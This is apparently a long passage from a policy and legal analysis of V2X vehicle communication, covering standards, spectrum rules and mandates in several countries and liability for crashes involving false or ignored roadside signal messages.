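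More participants can also make agreement slower. If each of 20 delegations has a 3% probability of objecting to a given clause, the clause passes without objection 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). With 40 delegations, this falls to 30%. Still, the companies already taking part account for much of the delay so far. 5GAA blames the complexity of coordinating carmakers, road operators, mobile operators and governments. Paying a few experts to represent cyclists, pedestrians and cities would add little delay, especially if they joined while the use case was still under discussion. A draft is easy to change at that stage, whereas changing it after the Plugtest requires every company to revise its product.

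### Could one firm or government decide instead?

A dominant company can establish a standard faster than a committee can. Tesla developed its own charging connector and opened the design to others in November 2022. Within about a year, most carmakers in North America had announced they would adopt it, and SAE had published a first specification. But Tesla had already built a large charging network that rivals' customers wanted to use. Volkswagen's 2.3 million equipped cars offer far less benefit to a newcomer. A company that owned the interface could also change it to suit its own cars or raise the price of access once others depended on it.

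A government can end a dispute about radios, as China's did, and can consider pedestrians' interests even if no delegate represents them. It can also choose badly, as when the FCC reserved spectrum for DSRC in 1999 and gave up on it two decades later. Weber also complained about the delay in mandating eCall, Europe's automatic emergency call from cars. The technology was ready in 2008, but the mandate arrived in 2018, by which time he considered it outdated.

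It is better for competitors to write the interface in an open process and for a public authority to set a deadline and break a deadlock. Europe's GSM mobile phone standard worked roughly this way. In 1987 network operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum committing them to start service by 1991, and European law reserved frequencies for the system. Each operator then had good reason to invest and to expect that the others would too. The carmakers' memorandum of 2012 had no comparable backing, and Volkswagen's Golf appeared seven years later.

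## What governments require of vehicles and radio spectrum

Reserving frequencies helped GSM because telephone operators were already eager to build networks. The same measure has done much less for V2X, since it keeps other users out of a band but doesn't make anyone transmit in it. Governments have stronger instruments too, which differ in whom they oblige to act:

| Instrument | Who has to act | Example |
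|---|---|---|
| Reserving spectrum | Other radio users, who must keep out | United States, 1999 |
| Choosing a radio | Anyone who wants to transmit | United States, 2020 |
| Setting a standard for vehicles that have V2X | Makers that choose to fit it | India's draft, from October 2027 |
| Requiring V2X in new vehicles | Every maker | India's draft, from October 2028 |
| Funding roadside units | Nobody, though recipients accept conditions | American and European grants |
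| Awarding safety-rating points | Nobody | Euro NCAP and China's C-NCAP |

No large car market yet requires V2X in ordinary new cars.

### American spectrum without American radios

The FCC designated 75 MHz for DSRC in 1999, after consulting the Department of Transportation, and issued licensing rules in 2003. Neither required carmakers to install DSRC radios. In January 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring V2V in all new light vehicles, phased in over three years. The proposal specified DSRC and allowed other technologies only if they could exchange messages with it, which LTE-V2X cannot do. NHTSA never issued a final rule.

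The FCC gave 45 of the 75 MHz to Wi-Fi in 2020, partly because of the lack of DSRC services. It also argued that other frequencies and technologies could provide the same safety features, or already did, and that the extra spectrum would allow faster Wi-Fi. The argument about alternatives holds for vehicles that a radar or camera can detect and for ice warnings, which can travel over the mobile network, but it is weak for a cyclist hidden behind a van.

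The government had helped cause the lack of DSRC services. NHTSA controlled the vehicle requirements and the FCC controlled the spectrum, so an effective policy needed both agencies. Carmakers had little reason to install radios while NHTSA left its proposal pending and the FCC was reconsidering the spectrum. By the time NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023, the FCC had already decided to phase out the radio it depended on.

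ITS America and the association of state highway officials asked a federal appeals court to restore the lower 45 MHz. An amateur radio group asked it to strike down the whole order. In 2022 the court rejected all their arguments. It considered whether the FCC had acted within its powers and given adequate reasons, not whether Wi-Fi was the better use of the spectrum. Carmakers also petitioned the FCC to reverse its decision, and the agency refused in March 2024.

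The FCC chose C-V2X in 2020, but its technical rules still prescribed DSRC. Until the first waivers in April 2023, a road authority could routinely license DSRC, which was being phased out, but needed special permission to use C-V2X. The final rules for C-V2X took effect in February 2025, more than four years after the decision.

### A required radio and an optional standard

The 2024 order requires anyone transmitting in the remaining 30 MHz to use C-V2X, but it does not specify which generation. The FCC had asked whether to write 3GPP's Release 14 (LTE-V2X) or Release 16 (which includes NR-V2X) into its rules. T-Mobile replied that naming a release would freeze the technology and quickly make the rules outdated. The Institute of Transportation Engineers warned of a "regulatory ceiling" and expected Release 14 equipment to stay in use even after Release 16 became dominant. Autotalks wanted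 the rules to name releases to ensure interoperability.

The FCC sided with those who opposed naming a standard, but said it expects future versions to be compatible "forwards and backwards". That expectation is hard to reconcile with the design of the radios, since 3GPP did not design NR-V2X to be compatible with LTE-V2X. A carmaker could sell a car that has only an NR-V2X radio and meets the FCC's limits on power and frequency, but cannot communicate directly with cars built to the current American profile.

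The order does set priorities among messages. Those that protect life come first, then other public safety messages, then anything else that improves traffic. Companies and advocacy groups disagreed about the last category:

- The Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge wanted to exclude commercial uses. They feared that companies would neglect safety messages in favor of services that bring in money sooner.
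- MEMA, a suppliers' association, and ITS America replied that a ban would discourage companies from building V2X at all. ITS America expected fewer vehicles to have the safety functions as a result.
- NCTA, which represents the cable industry, objected that licensees would get valuable spectrum without an auction. It saw only safety-of-life services as a possible justification.

The FCC allowed lower-priority uses, partly because nobody had defined "commercial" for V2X. It refused to auction the licenses because they are not exclusive. The FCC had reserved one channel for safety-of-life messages when the band was 75 MHz wide, but it did not reserve one when the band was reduced to 30 MHz.

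For now, the suppliers have the better argument. American channels are nearly empty, so parking payments don't delay emergency warnings, and they may help pay for the radio. The priority rule will matter much more once most cars transmit. The FCC has said it will keep reviewing how companies use the band.

The United States does not require carmakers to install V2X equipment, but it restricts where that equipment can come from. In January 2025 the Commerce Department finalized a ban on certain connected-vehicle software and hardware linked to China or Russia. The ban applies to software from model year 2027 and to hardware from model year 2030, so carmakers that install V2X equipment must check its origin.

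### The last days of DSRC

DSRC operation becomes illegal in the United States on December 14, 2026. According to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), road authorities could not register new DSRC roadside units after February 11, 2025. They can convert existing units to C-V2X or run both systems in parallel until the deadline, when the FCC will remove any remaining DSRC units from the authorities' licenses.

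The same notice shows how little there was to convert. The FCC had 124 active licensees and described DSRC deployment over two decades as "extremely sparse". Of these, 82 had failed to certify on time that they had left the lower 45 MHz, so their licenses had ended automatically. The FCC thought many of them probably had no roadside units there in the first place. It reinstated those that had left the band in time, provided they certified this by May 12, 2025.

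The authorities that built DSRC networks have to pay for replacements themselves. The FCC offered neither compensation for the transition nor additional spectrum, according to Venable's *FCC Adopts Final Rules on C-V2X in 5.9 GHz for Auto Safety* (2024). Early users of C-V2X, by contrast, can keep operating equipment that the FCC authorized under the waivers, as 5GAA's *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025) explains.

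A late extension looks unlikely. The law firm Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026) lists no 5.9 GHz items on the agenda for the FCC's next open meeting, which is on December 17, three days after the deadline. FCC staff could still grant individual waivers without a meeting, as they did for C-V2X.

### Grants that nobody has to spend on V2X

The House transport bills of 2026 would pay for communication equipment on roads but would not require it in vehicles. ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) lists no V2X mandate in any of the three bills that House committees approved in May. The largest, the BUILD America 250 Act, passed its committee by 62 votes to 2 and would spend $580 billion over five years. It would allow, but not require, states to use money from four existing highway programs for "digital infrastructure", which covers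 communication systems, sensors and software.

ATTAIN, a grant program for advanced transport technology, would get $60 million a year, with at most a tenth going to any single recipient. Assuming an installed roadside unit costs $20,000, the program's entire budget could buy 3,000 a year. At that rate, equipping all of the roughly 330,000 traffic signals in the United States would take over a century. The 2024 U.S. deployment plan aims for V2X on a fifth of the national highway system by 2028, but its targets are not binding.

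The bills do mandate other technology. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give NHTSA three years to require automatic emergency braking that responds to cyclists and motorcyclists. Another bill would set a safety framework for driverless trucks. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the truck is safe enough. Staff who assist the trucks remotely would need a commercial driver's license. ITS America's summary mentions no requirement for the trucks to communicate with other vehicles.

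None of this has become law. Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) reported in June that the Senate was still writing its version. In July, Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that the House vote would have to wait until after the August recess, with existing programs due to expire on September 30. By November, attention had moved to a long-term bill in 2027. The likely Democratic leader of the House committee wants to start from the BUILD Act, while Davis (2026) argues for a fresh start in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. The committee will have many new members by 2027 because of the elections, so the provisions on digital infrastructure could change or disappear.

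### Europe's blocked regulation

The European Commission's C-ITS regulation of March 2019 would have required carmakers and road operators that chose to deploy C-ITS to follow common specifications, but it would not have required V2X in any car. The specifications called for ITS-G5 for direct communication. Other radios could have been added later, after a review, if they worked with the equipment already in use.

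The Council, which represents national governments, objected to this regulation in July 2019, and its objection alone was enough to block it. The European Parliament's transport committee had also recommended an objection, but the full Parliament rejected that recommendation in April. The Commission's 2026 report nevertheless attributes the regulation's failure to objections from both institutions. Opponents wanted rules that left room for C-V2X.

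The compatibility condition would have made that difficult because LTE-V2X and ITS-G5 radios cannot decode each other's messages. A maker of C-V2X cars might have had to add an ITS-G5 radio. Supporters could reply that the rule was meant to require this, since the two groups of cars would not communicate otherwise. The Council's veto left the choice of radio open, and seven years later European carmakers still disagree about it.

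The amended ITS Directive puts more obligations on governments than on carmakers. National authorities must make data such as speed limits and road closures available in digital form, on a timetable that depends on the type of data and road. The directive's rules for C-ITS are again conditional. Once the Commission has adopted specifications, anyone who deploys a service must follow them. The Commission is preparing new specifications, but Parliament or the Council could block these as well.

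European spectrum law doesn't settle the dispute either. A 2020 Commission decision makes 5875 to 5935 MHz available for safety-related transport systems, twice as much spectrum as in the United States. Road traffic has priority in the lower 40 MHz and urban rail in the upper 20. The decision doesn't specify a radio technology, so ITS-G5 and C-V2X can both use the band. Decision 2026/1800 deals with wider channels, which suit long messages such as collective perception reports. But 40 MHz holds four 10 MHz channels or two 20 MHz channels, so wider channels leave less room to keep two incompatible systems on separate channels.

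The European Union has mandated other car technology, requiring eCall in new car models since 2018 and automatic emergency braking since 2022. Both work even if no other car has them, which makes the case for them much easier to prove.

### China, Japan and South Korea

| | Spectrum for direct V2X | Radio | V2X required in new vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5895–5925 MHz | C-V2X | No |
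| European Union | 5875–5935 MHz, shared with rail | Not specified | No |
| China | 5905–5925 MHz | LTE-V2X | No |
| Japan | One channel around 760 MHz, 5.9 GHz planned | Japanese system | No |
| South Korea | 70 MHz reserved in 2016 | LTE-V2X, chosen in 2023 | No |
| India | 5875–5925 MHz | LTE-V2X planned | Proposed from October 2028 |

In 2018 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reserved 20 MHz for LTE-V2X, choosing the band and the radio technology together. The government has since relied mostly on public fleets and roadside equipment. In January 2024 five ministries invited cities to apply for pilots of vehicle-road-cloud integration. Their notice called for C-V2X in every vehicle in the trials and in half of new public-service vehicles, such as buses and taxis. It only encouraged C-V2X in privately sold cars with driver assistance. This approach gives suppliers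 some guaranteed orders without forcing carmakers to raise prices for ordinary buyers. It also leaves out most new cars, which helps explain why so few of them have C-V2X.

Japan started early and chose its own frequency. Since 2015, Toyota has sold cars there with a system that uses a single channel at 760 MHz, where signals bend around buildings better than at 5.9 GHz. However, the channel is too narrow for much beyond basic messages, and foreign carmakers have no use for the radio outside Japan. Japan's communications ministry has been planning to add up to 30 MHz at 5.9 GHz. Existing cars would still need the old channel for years, so Japan may end up using both.

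South Korea reserved 70 MHz in 2016 and at first built roadside equipment with the Wi-Fi-based radio. The transport ministry favored that radio, while the science ministry, which manages spectrum, favored LTE-V2X. The two agreed to test LTE-V2X before deciding, and chose it as the only system in December 2023. The process took several years, but few private cars had either radio, so hardly any owners lost anything by the switch. Testing before a national choice costs little compared with replacing radios afterward. However, testing does not get radios installed in cars, and South Korea does not yet require them.

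### India's proposal to equip every new vehicle

India is going further than any of these countries. In June 2026 the government exempted V2X devices in the 5875 to 5925 MHz band from radio licensing, NDTV reports. In August the road transport ministry published draft requirements for vehicles (Telangana Today, 2026). Vehicles built from October 1, 2027 that have V2V would have to meet the Indian standard AIS-230. From October 1, 2028, all new vehicles in the covered categories, including two-wheelers, cars, buses and trucks, would need V2V.

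The plan's main advantage is its breadth. India registers very roughly 25 million new vehicles a year and has a fleet of about 350 million. Assume that these numbers stay constant, that no equipped vehicle leaves the fleet within ten years, and that only about 6 million of the new vehicles are not two-wheelers. The share of random encounters in which both vehicles have V2V then grows like this:

| Years after the deadline | All new vehicles | All except two-wheelers |
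|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 51% | 3% |

Leaving two-wheelers out of the mandate would nearly cancel its effect. But the radio adds most to the price of motorcycles, and engineers have the least experience with it on them.

The rule is not final. Business Today's *India's next road safety upgrade?* (2026) reported a 30-day comment period, NDTV still described the notification as a draft in August, and no final version had been reported by early December.

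5GAA (2026) supported the aim in its response of August 26 but objected that AIS-230 was "not yet finalised". A government committee had considered the standard in May. The response came 13 months before the deadline for vehicles with voluntary V2V and 25 months before the mandate. A carmaker typically needs three or four years to develop a new model. It could add a radio to an existing design faster, but only once it knows what the radio has to do. A national credential system also has to be ready to issue certificates.

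5GAA accepted October 2028 as a first milestone but suggested phasing in the mandate from then on, with new models before existing ones and separate dates for different kinds of vehicle. It also wanted the government to clarify the rules for units that owners add to older vehicles. 5GAA's members sell C-V2X, so it has an interest in seeing the mandate succeed, and its warning about the timetable deserves weight. It did not criticize the choice of radio, in which it has the same interest.

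India's plan would combine parts from different regions. According to 5GAA, a government task force agreed to start from ETSI's Release 2 messages and 20 MHz for LTE-V2X. A European maker could reuse its message software but not an ITS-G5 radio, and an American maker could reuse its radio design but would need new message software. India is a large enough market to justify this work, but a smaller country that chose its own combination might find few suppliers.

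India also plans to introduce safety technology in an unusual order. Hindustan Times' *Govt proposes mandatory automatic emergency braking in new car models* (2026) reports that a separate draft would require automatic emergency braking in new car models from October 2030 and in existing models from October 2032. All new cars would therefore need a V2V radio two to four years before they needed automatic braking. Automatic braking is useful even in the first car that has it, because the car can stop for any vehicle its sensors detect, but a V2V radio is of little use until other vehicles have one too.

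One argument for this order is that a technology that needs many users should start early. V2V can also cover motorcycles, on which automatic braking is difficult because sudden deceleration can throw the rider off. For cars, though, spending the same money on automatic braking would prevent crashes sooner. V2V radio can only warn drivers, and many would get their first useful warning years after buying the car.

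### Points for a safety rating

Euro NCAP and its Chinese counterpart, C-NCAP, crash-test new cars and publish star ratings. Neither can stop a carmaker from selling a car with no stars, but buyers, insurers and fleet managers consider the ratings, and carmakers often design a model to earn five stars.

European safety ratings have prepared the way for laws before. Euro NCAP began to reward automatic emergency braking in 2014, eight years before the European Union required it in new models. By then carmakers had fitted it to many cars, and regulators had evidence of how it performed in traffic. The same could happen with V2X. Rating points would also give carmakers something in return for fitting a radio, since much of its benefit goes to people around the car, who did not pay for it.

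Safety-rating points encourage carmakers to install direct V2X radios only if the radios are the cheapest way to earn the points. Suppose a carmaker needs one more point for a fifth star and can get it with either a $100 direct radio or a $10 software change that sends hazard warnings through the car's existing mobile connection. It will choose the software. Euro NCAP's draft gives credit for either, which is reasonable for a warning about road works a kilometer ahead. To reward direct communication specifically, a protocol would need a test in which a warning sent over the mobile network arrives too late, or in which the mobile connection is off.

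C-NCAP is closer to this because its 2024 protocol includes V2X tests, one of them with a car that emerges from behind an obstacle. On-board sensors detect such a car late, so the test measures a benefit that radio can add to them. But the low share of Chinese cars with C-V2X suggests that most makers do not yet think the points justify the price of the equipment.

### Mandate early or wait?

Supporters of an early mandate can argue that carmakers are waiting for one another to adopt V2X, and that a law applying to all of them on the same day would remove the reason to wait. Experience in the United States supports this argument, because few cars there have V2X even though the government has allocated spectrum and chosen a radio technology.

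The usual objection is lock-in. A government may choose a radio that soon becomes outdated, and then be stuck with it. A simple model helps to show how much this would matter. Assume that cars last exactly 15 years, sales stay constant, and every new car has a radio from the day of the mandate. In the pessimistic case, the government switches to an incompatible radio after ten years. The table gives the share of random encounters in which two cars can communicate directly:

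| Year | Mandate now, same radio throughout | Mandate now, incompatible radio from year 10 | No mandate until year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 10 | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| 15 | 100% | 56% | 11% |
| 20 | 100% | 56% | 44% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An early mandate never covers fewer encounters than waiting, even if the government picks the wrong radio. This is because cars with the old radio can still communicate with each other, and as many cars have the new radio as would have if the government had waited. This assumes that the two systems use separate channels, which is harder to arrange in the 20 MHz reserved in China or the 30 MHz reserved in the United States than in Europe's band. If they shared a channel, interference would reduce these figures.

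The main loss from a bad choice is therefore money, not coverage. At NHTSA's estimate of $135 to $301 per vehicle, ten years of radios for 15 million new American vehicles a year would cost about $20 billion to $45 billion. Whether that is too much depends on how many crashes the radios prevent before they are replaced, and nobody has tested the projections of that number on a large fleet. A country that waits saves the money but gives up the chance to test them.

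The model also shows how lock-in arises. By year 10, two thirds of cars have the old radio, and keeping it would bring full coverage five years later. Switching would limit coverage to about half for most of the next decade, which a government would be reluctant to accept for a somewhat better radio. The FCC could abandon DSRC with little harm to drivers only because hardly anyone was using it. If a mandate had succeeded, abandoning DSRC would have been far harder, and the 45 MHz that went to Wi-Fi would probably have stayed with cars.

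Cars can outlast the mobile networks they rely on, as is happening with eCall, Europe's emergency call system for vehicles. The original rules tied eCall to older networks, which operators are now closing to free capacity for newer ones. The European Union has changed the rules so that new models use 4G or 5G, but millions of older cars have units that cannot use either. These cars will lose eCall when the last compatible network in their area shuts down, often well before their owners scrap them.

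The best answer to this is to require newer radios to work with older ones. A law could let carmakers adopt a newer radio whenever they like, as long as the car can still exchange basic safety messages with older radios. The Commission tried something similar in 2019 and failed, partly because the condition favored the system already in use. Agreement would be easier before either side has millions of cars on the road, as in India now.

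Delaying a decision makes sense when the delay has a purpose and an end. South Korea used the time to test a second radio and then chose between the two. The United States left a proposed mandate undecided for almost seven years, during which carmakers could neither rely on it nor dismiss it. A prompt refusal would have been better, because carmakers would have known to look for a reason other than the law to fit radios.

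On this record, India's broad mandate is more promising than another reservation of spectrum, but setting a fixed date while AIS-230 is unfinished is a mistake. The ministry could instead count the deadline from the day it publishes the final standard, for instance two years for new models and three for all others. Carmakers would still have the certainty of a deadline, and committee delays would not shorten their testing time. Until then, the government could equip its own buses, ambulances and fire engines, which would test the standard on Indian roads before 25 million vehicles a year depend on it.

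## What legal weight a standard carries and who is liable when communication fails

A company that ignores a technical standard normally breaks no law, because standards are voluntary. India's draft mandate would change this for AIS-230, since nobody could sell a new vehicle that failed it. Legislators, approval authorities, public buyers and courts can all give a standard legal force:

| Route | Effect | Example |
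|---|---|---|
| Citation in a law | Binds everyone the law covers | American radio rules that cited a DSRC standard |
| Presumption of conformity | In the EU, following the standard counts as meeting the law, though other ways remain open | ETSI's EN 302 571 for 5.9 GHz radios |
| Type approval | A vehicle that fails cannot go on sale | AIS-230 in India's draft |
| Procurement | Binds suppliers that want the contract | A city's tender for roadside units |
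| Evidence in court | Helps a judge or jury decide how careful a company should have been | ISO 26262 after an electronic brake failure |

A presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirement that the standard supports. A manufacturer that follows EN 302 571 can presume that its radio uses the spectrum efficiently, as European law requires. The presumption doesn't cover interoperability, so an ITS-G5 unit and an LTE-V2X unit can both be legal but unable to exchange messages.

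Naming a standard in procurement has a similar weakness, because a public buyer in the EU generally has to accept an equivalent one. That makes sense for guardrails, but a radio of equal quality is useless if passing cars can't decode its messages. A city does better to specify the function, for example by requiring that the radio exchange signal messages with cars built to the European profile.

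Courts can also demand more than a standard does. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about side airbags that had fired when a car hit potholes. It held that a carmaker must use the safest design that current science and technology allow, within reason, even if the rest of the industry does less.

### A fixed edition or the latest one

A law that cites a standard must make clear which edition applies. American federal agencies can cite only an edition they have approved, and they must issue a new rule to cite a later one. The FCC adopted a 2003 standard for DSRC and kept it in its rules for a decade after IEEE published 802.11p.

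India's draft takes the opposite approach. 5GAA points out that it cites AIS-230 as "amended from time to time", so a committee could change what every manufacturer has to build without a new notification from the ministry. The ministry would keep some control because it oversees that committee, but the public decision would come before anyone knew what the standard required.

For V2X, a law that always requires the latest edition of a standard carries an extra risk, because a new edition may be incompatible with older cars. When SAE published an incompatible edition of its message dictionary, such a law would have forced carmakers to use it, and their cars could not have communicated properly with older ones until SAE restored compatibility in 2024.

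A better method is to let an official adopt each new edition of a standard. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the BUILD America 250 Act would define key terms by SAE's automation taxonomy, including later editions that the Secretary of Transportation adopts. Despite that title, only a House committee had passed the bill. This method does not have to be slow. The European Commission used it to update the standards in its eCall law in February 2024 and again in July 2025.

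An unfinished standard can also leave a gap in the law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles, left out a common data format for platoons that mix vehicle brands because standardization was still under way.

### When a private document becomes part of EU law

A European standards body writes a harmonized standard at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, following it gives a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

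In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after the stone fill under the floors of a Dublin building swelled and the builder had to pay for repairs. The Irish Supreme Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which held that it could interpret the harmonized standard for such stone because the standard forms part of EU law. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under a private contract. By the same logic, a CE mark on a roadside unit would not settle a dispute between a city and its supplier.

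If standards are law, people should be able to read them. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonized standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in disclosure was overriding. The ruling gives people access on request but does not abolish copyright in standards.

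It changes little for V2X so far, because ETSI already offers its standards free of charge and SAE's are not harmonized standards. It could matter more if the Commission's future C-ITS specifications rely on harmonized standards from CEN, which are normally sold.

A law can also cite a standard directly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a directive that required ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions. It held that standards not published in the EU's Official Journal cannot bind the general public, but can bind companies that have access to them. A V2X standard could therefore bind a carmaker even if an injured cyclist would have to buy a copy to read it.

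### What the UN rules on automated driving require

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules are split into two texts because there are two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

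Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

The global regulation has no automatic effect. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the text, and notifies the UN forum if it cannot. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" write it into its regulations. China was preparing a national rule based on the draft but with more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

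Neither text requires V2X. They rely on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after launch more than on pass-or-fail tests of the car. The draft of the global regulation required that a car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it detect whatever is relevant to its driving, but it did not mandate any technology. Proposed guidance compares the system with a competent and careful human driver, GlobalAutoRegs reports, and such a driver has no radio to reveal a cyclist behind a van.

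A manufacturer may still use V2X. One proposal for the guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would let the system description include information from outside the vehicle that the manufacturer uses to meet a requirement. The manufacturer would then have to defend that choice in the safety case, which is hard to do for another party's roadside unit if its failure rate is unknown to the manufacturer.

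GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* lists connectivity and external signals to other road users among the topics the original texts did not address. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* reports that the draft regulation referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only one, remote termination.

A second phase of work is due to take up these topics, starting with a meeting in The Hague on December 7. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Its terms of reference require consensus and technology-neutral rules, so it is unlikely to prescribe a particular radio technology. It could still set rules for how a car handles the messages it receives.

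### European, German and British law

The EU's own regulation is similar. As adopted in 2022, it requires an automated vehicle to interact safely with others, for example with its indicators and horn. The vehicle must also anticipate pedestrians and cyclists hidden by an obstacle, but the manufacturer decides how. If the vehicle needs external equipment, the approval documents and operating manual must describe it. The regulation also includes connectivity problems and miscommunication among the critical situations a system may face.

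A 2021 German act requires driverless vehicles to have stable and protected radio links, especially to a technical supervisor, a person who can approve maneuvers or switch the system off. If the link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. Robotaxis already work this way. German law does not require a connection to other road users.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety benchmark and does not require V2X. But it lets the government require local authorities to supply digital information about their traffic rules, such as closures and speed limits. A car could then receive notice of a closed street before its cameras detect the sign.

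### A roadside unit reports green while the lamp is red

A driverless car approaches a junction at 40 km/h. The signal facing it has been red for eight seconds, but the roadside unit is sending messages with valid signatures that indicate green. A technician entered the signal numbers in the wrong order after road works, so the unit reports the cross street's signal as the car's own. Glare from the low evening sun affects the car's camera, and the software calculates only a 60% probability that the signal is red, so it relies on the message. The car enters the junction and injures a cyclist who has a green light, causing her losses of €200,000.

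A car must stop at a red light, regardless of the signal information it receives by radio. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, ties this duty to the light itself, and no common traffic rule gives the broadcast the same legal status.

The victim of a crash may not have to work out who made the mistake. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable without fault, up to €10 million for injuries if the car was driving itself, and the keeper's insurer pays. British law requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate the victim first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. The claims below therefore often matter most to insurers, but the victim could also bring them.

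Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, covers products marketed after December 9, 2026. Cars marketed earlier stay under the 1985 directive. The new law treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A court deciding whether the car was defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A wrong message is foreseeable, and a cautiously designed car would have stopped when its camera detected a possible red light. The car maker can argue that the message had a valid signature, but a signature shows only who sent the message. The cyclist has a strong claim, and the technician's mistake does not reduce the amount the maker owes her.

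The roadside unit, including its software, is also a product. If the software mixed up the signals, the equipment supplier is liable. If it only broadcast the numbers the technician entered, the cyclist must show that the design was unsafe, for example because it lacked a check against conflicting greens. She cannot sue over the message alone, because the new directive does not treat information as a product. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, in the case of a reader who was hurt after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

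National law decides whether a road operator is liable, because product liability does not cover running a road. In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied a North Rhine-Westphalia statute to hold an authority liable without fault after its signals showed green to conflicting traffic. That case concerned lamps, so a court would have to extend the ruling to radio. Elsewhere the cyclist may need to prove carelessness, and a wrongly entered table would probably be enough to prove it. The ITS Directive leaves liability to existing law and creates no separate claim for false messages.

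**The certificate authority** correctly certified that the unit was genuine and had permission to send signal data. A claim against the authority would need another basis, such as evidence that it ignored reports of false messages for weeks.

The carmaker could bear more of the liability depending on how the message arrived. The new directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, and gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example. A manufacturer is liable for such a service if it authorized or consented to the connection. If the carmaker had bought the signal data from a company that sends them over the mobile network, it would probably be liable for errors in them. It has no such relationship with a public unit that broadcasts to everyone, and according to the directive's recitals, making a connection technically possible does not amount to consent.

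### The same crash in the United States

In the United States, state law governs these claims. Under a widely used test, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Here the alternative is a software rule that stops the vehicle if either the camera or the message indicates a red light. The only significant drawback is some unnecessary stops.

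| Defendant | Usual claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Car maker | Defective design, negligence | Few, if the logs show that the software preferred the message |
| Equipment supplier | Defective design or warnings | Proof that the unit itself, not the data entered, was at fault |
| Road operator | Negligence | Government immunity and caps on damages |
| Certificate authority | Negligence | Proof that it owed the cyclist a duty and broke it |

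Immunity usually protects policy decisions, such as whether to install roadside units. It gives less protection for careless work, which seems to include entering the numbers in the wrong order.

The rules on shared fault can affect the cyclist's compensation as much as the claims she brings. Suppose a jury puts her losses at $200,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the car maker and 40% to the city. In Arizona, where Waymo has long run robotaxis, each defendant normally pays only its own share. If immunity protects the city, the cyclist gets $120,000 and bears the remaining $80,000. Under the EU directive, she could collect the full amount from the car maker, which would then have to seek contribution from the others.

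V2X makes this difference more important because a crash that once involved a car and a lamp now also involves a supplier, a road operator and a certificate authority. Where each party pays only its own share, every additional party increases the risk that the victim will not recover full compensation.

### When the message was right but the car ignored it

Now suppose the unit correctly reported red. The sun's reflection made the camera detect green, and the software disregarded the message.

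If the car had the correct information but still drove through a red light, the cyclist no longer has a claim against the operator, the supplier or the certificate authority, and the claim against the car maker becomes easier to prove. In the EU, a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, and driving through a red light should qualify. In the United States, the cyclist no longer has to argue that a better design was possible, because the car already had the correct information.

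The maker is in a better position if the software could not verify the message, for instance because the city's certificate provider was not on the car's trust list. The security rules require the car to reject such messages. That explains why the radio did not help, but it does not excuse the maker for the camera's failure.

Liability for ignoring a radio warning hardly discourages carmakers from fitting radios where red-light crashes are concerned, since the maker would be liable for those even without a radio. It could discourage them more in cases such as a cyclist riding out from behind a van. A careful car with no radio might have been unable to avoid her, and its maker would then owe nothing under a defect claim. If the car had received a warning, it could have stopped, so the radio creates a liability when the car ignores the warning. The maker can avoid that liability by making the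 car act on warnings, and the law should not remove this incentive.

### When the car had no V2X

If the car had no V2X, that should make no difference in the red-light crash. People may expect a self-driving car to stop at a red light, and how it detects the light is up to the manufacturer.

The hidden cyclist's lawyer would have to argue that the car should have had a radio. An American precedent, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerns another kind of radio. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the East Coast. They had no working receivers, so they missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

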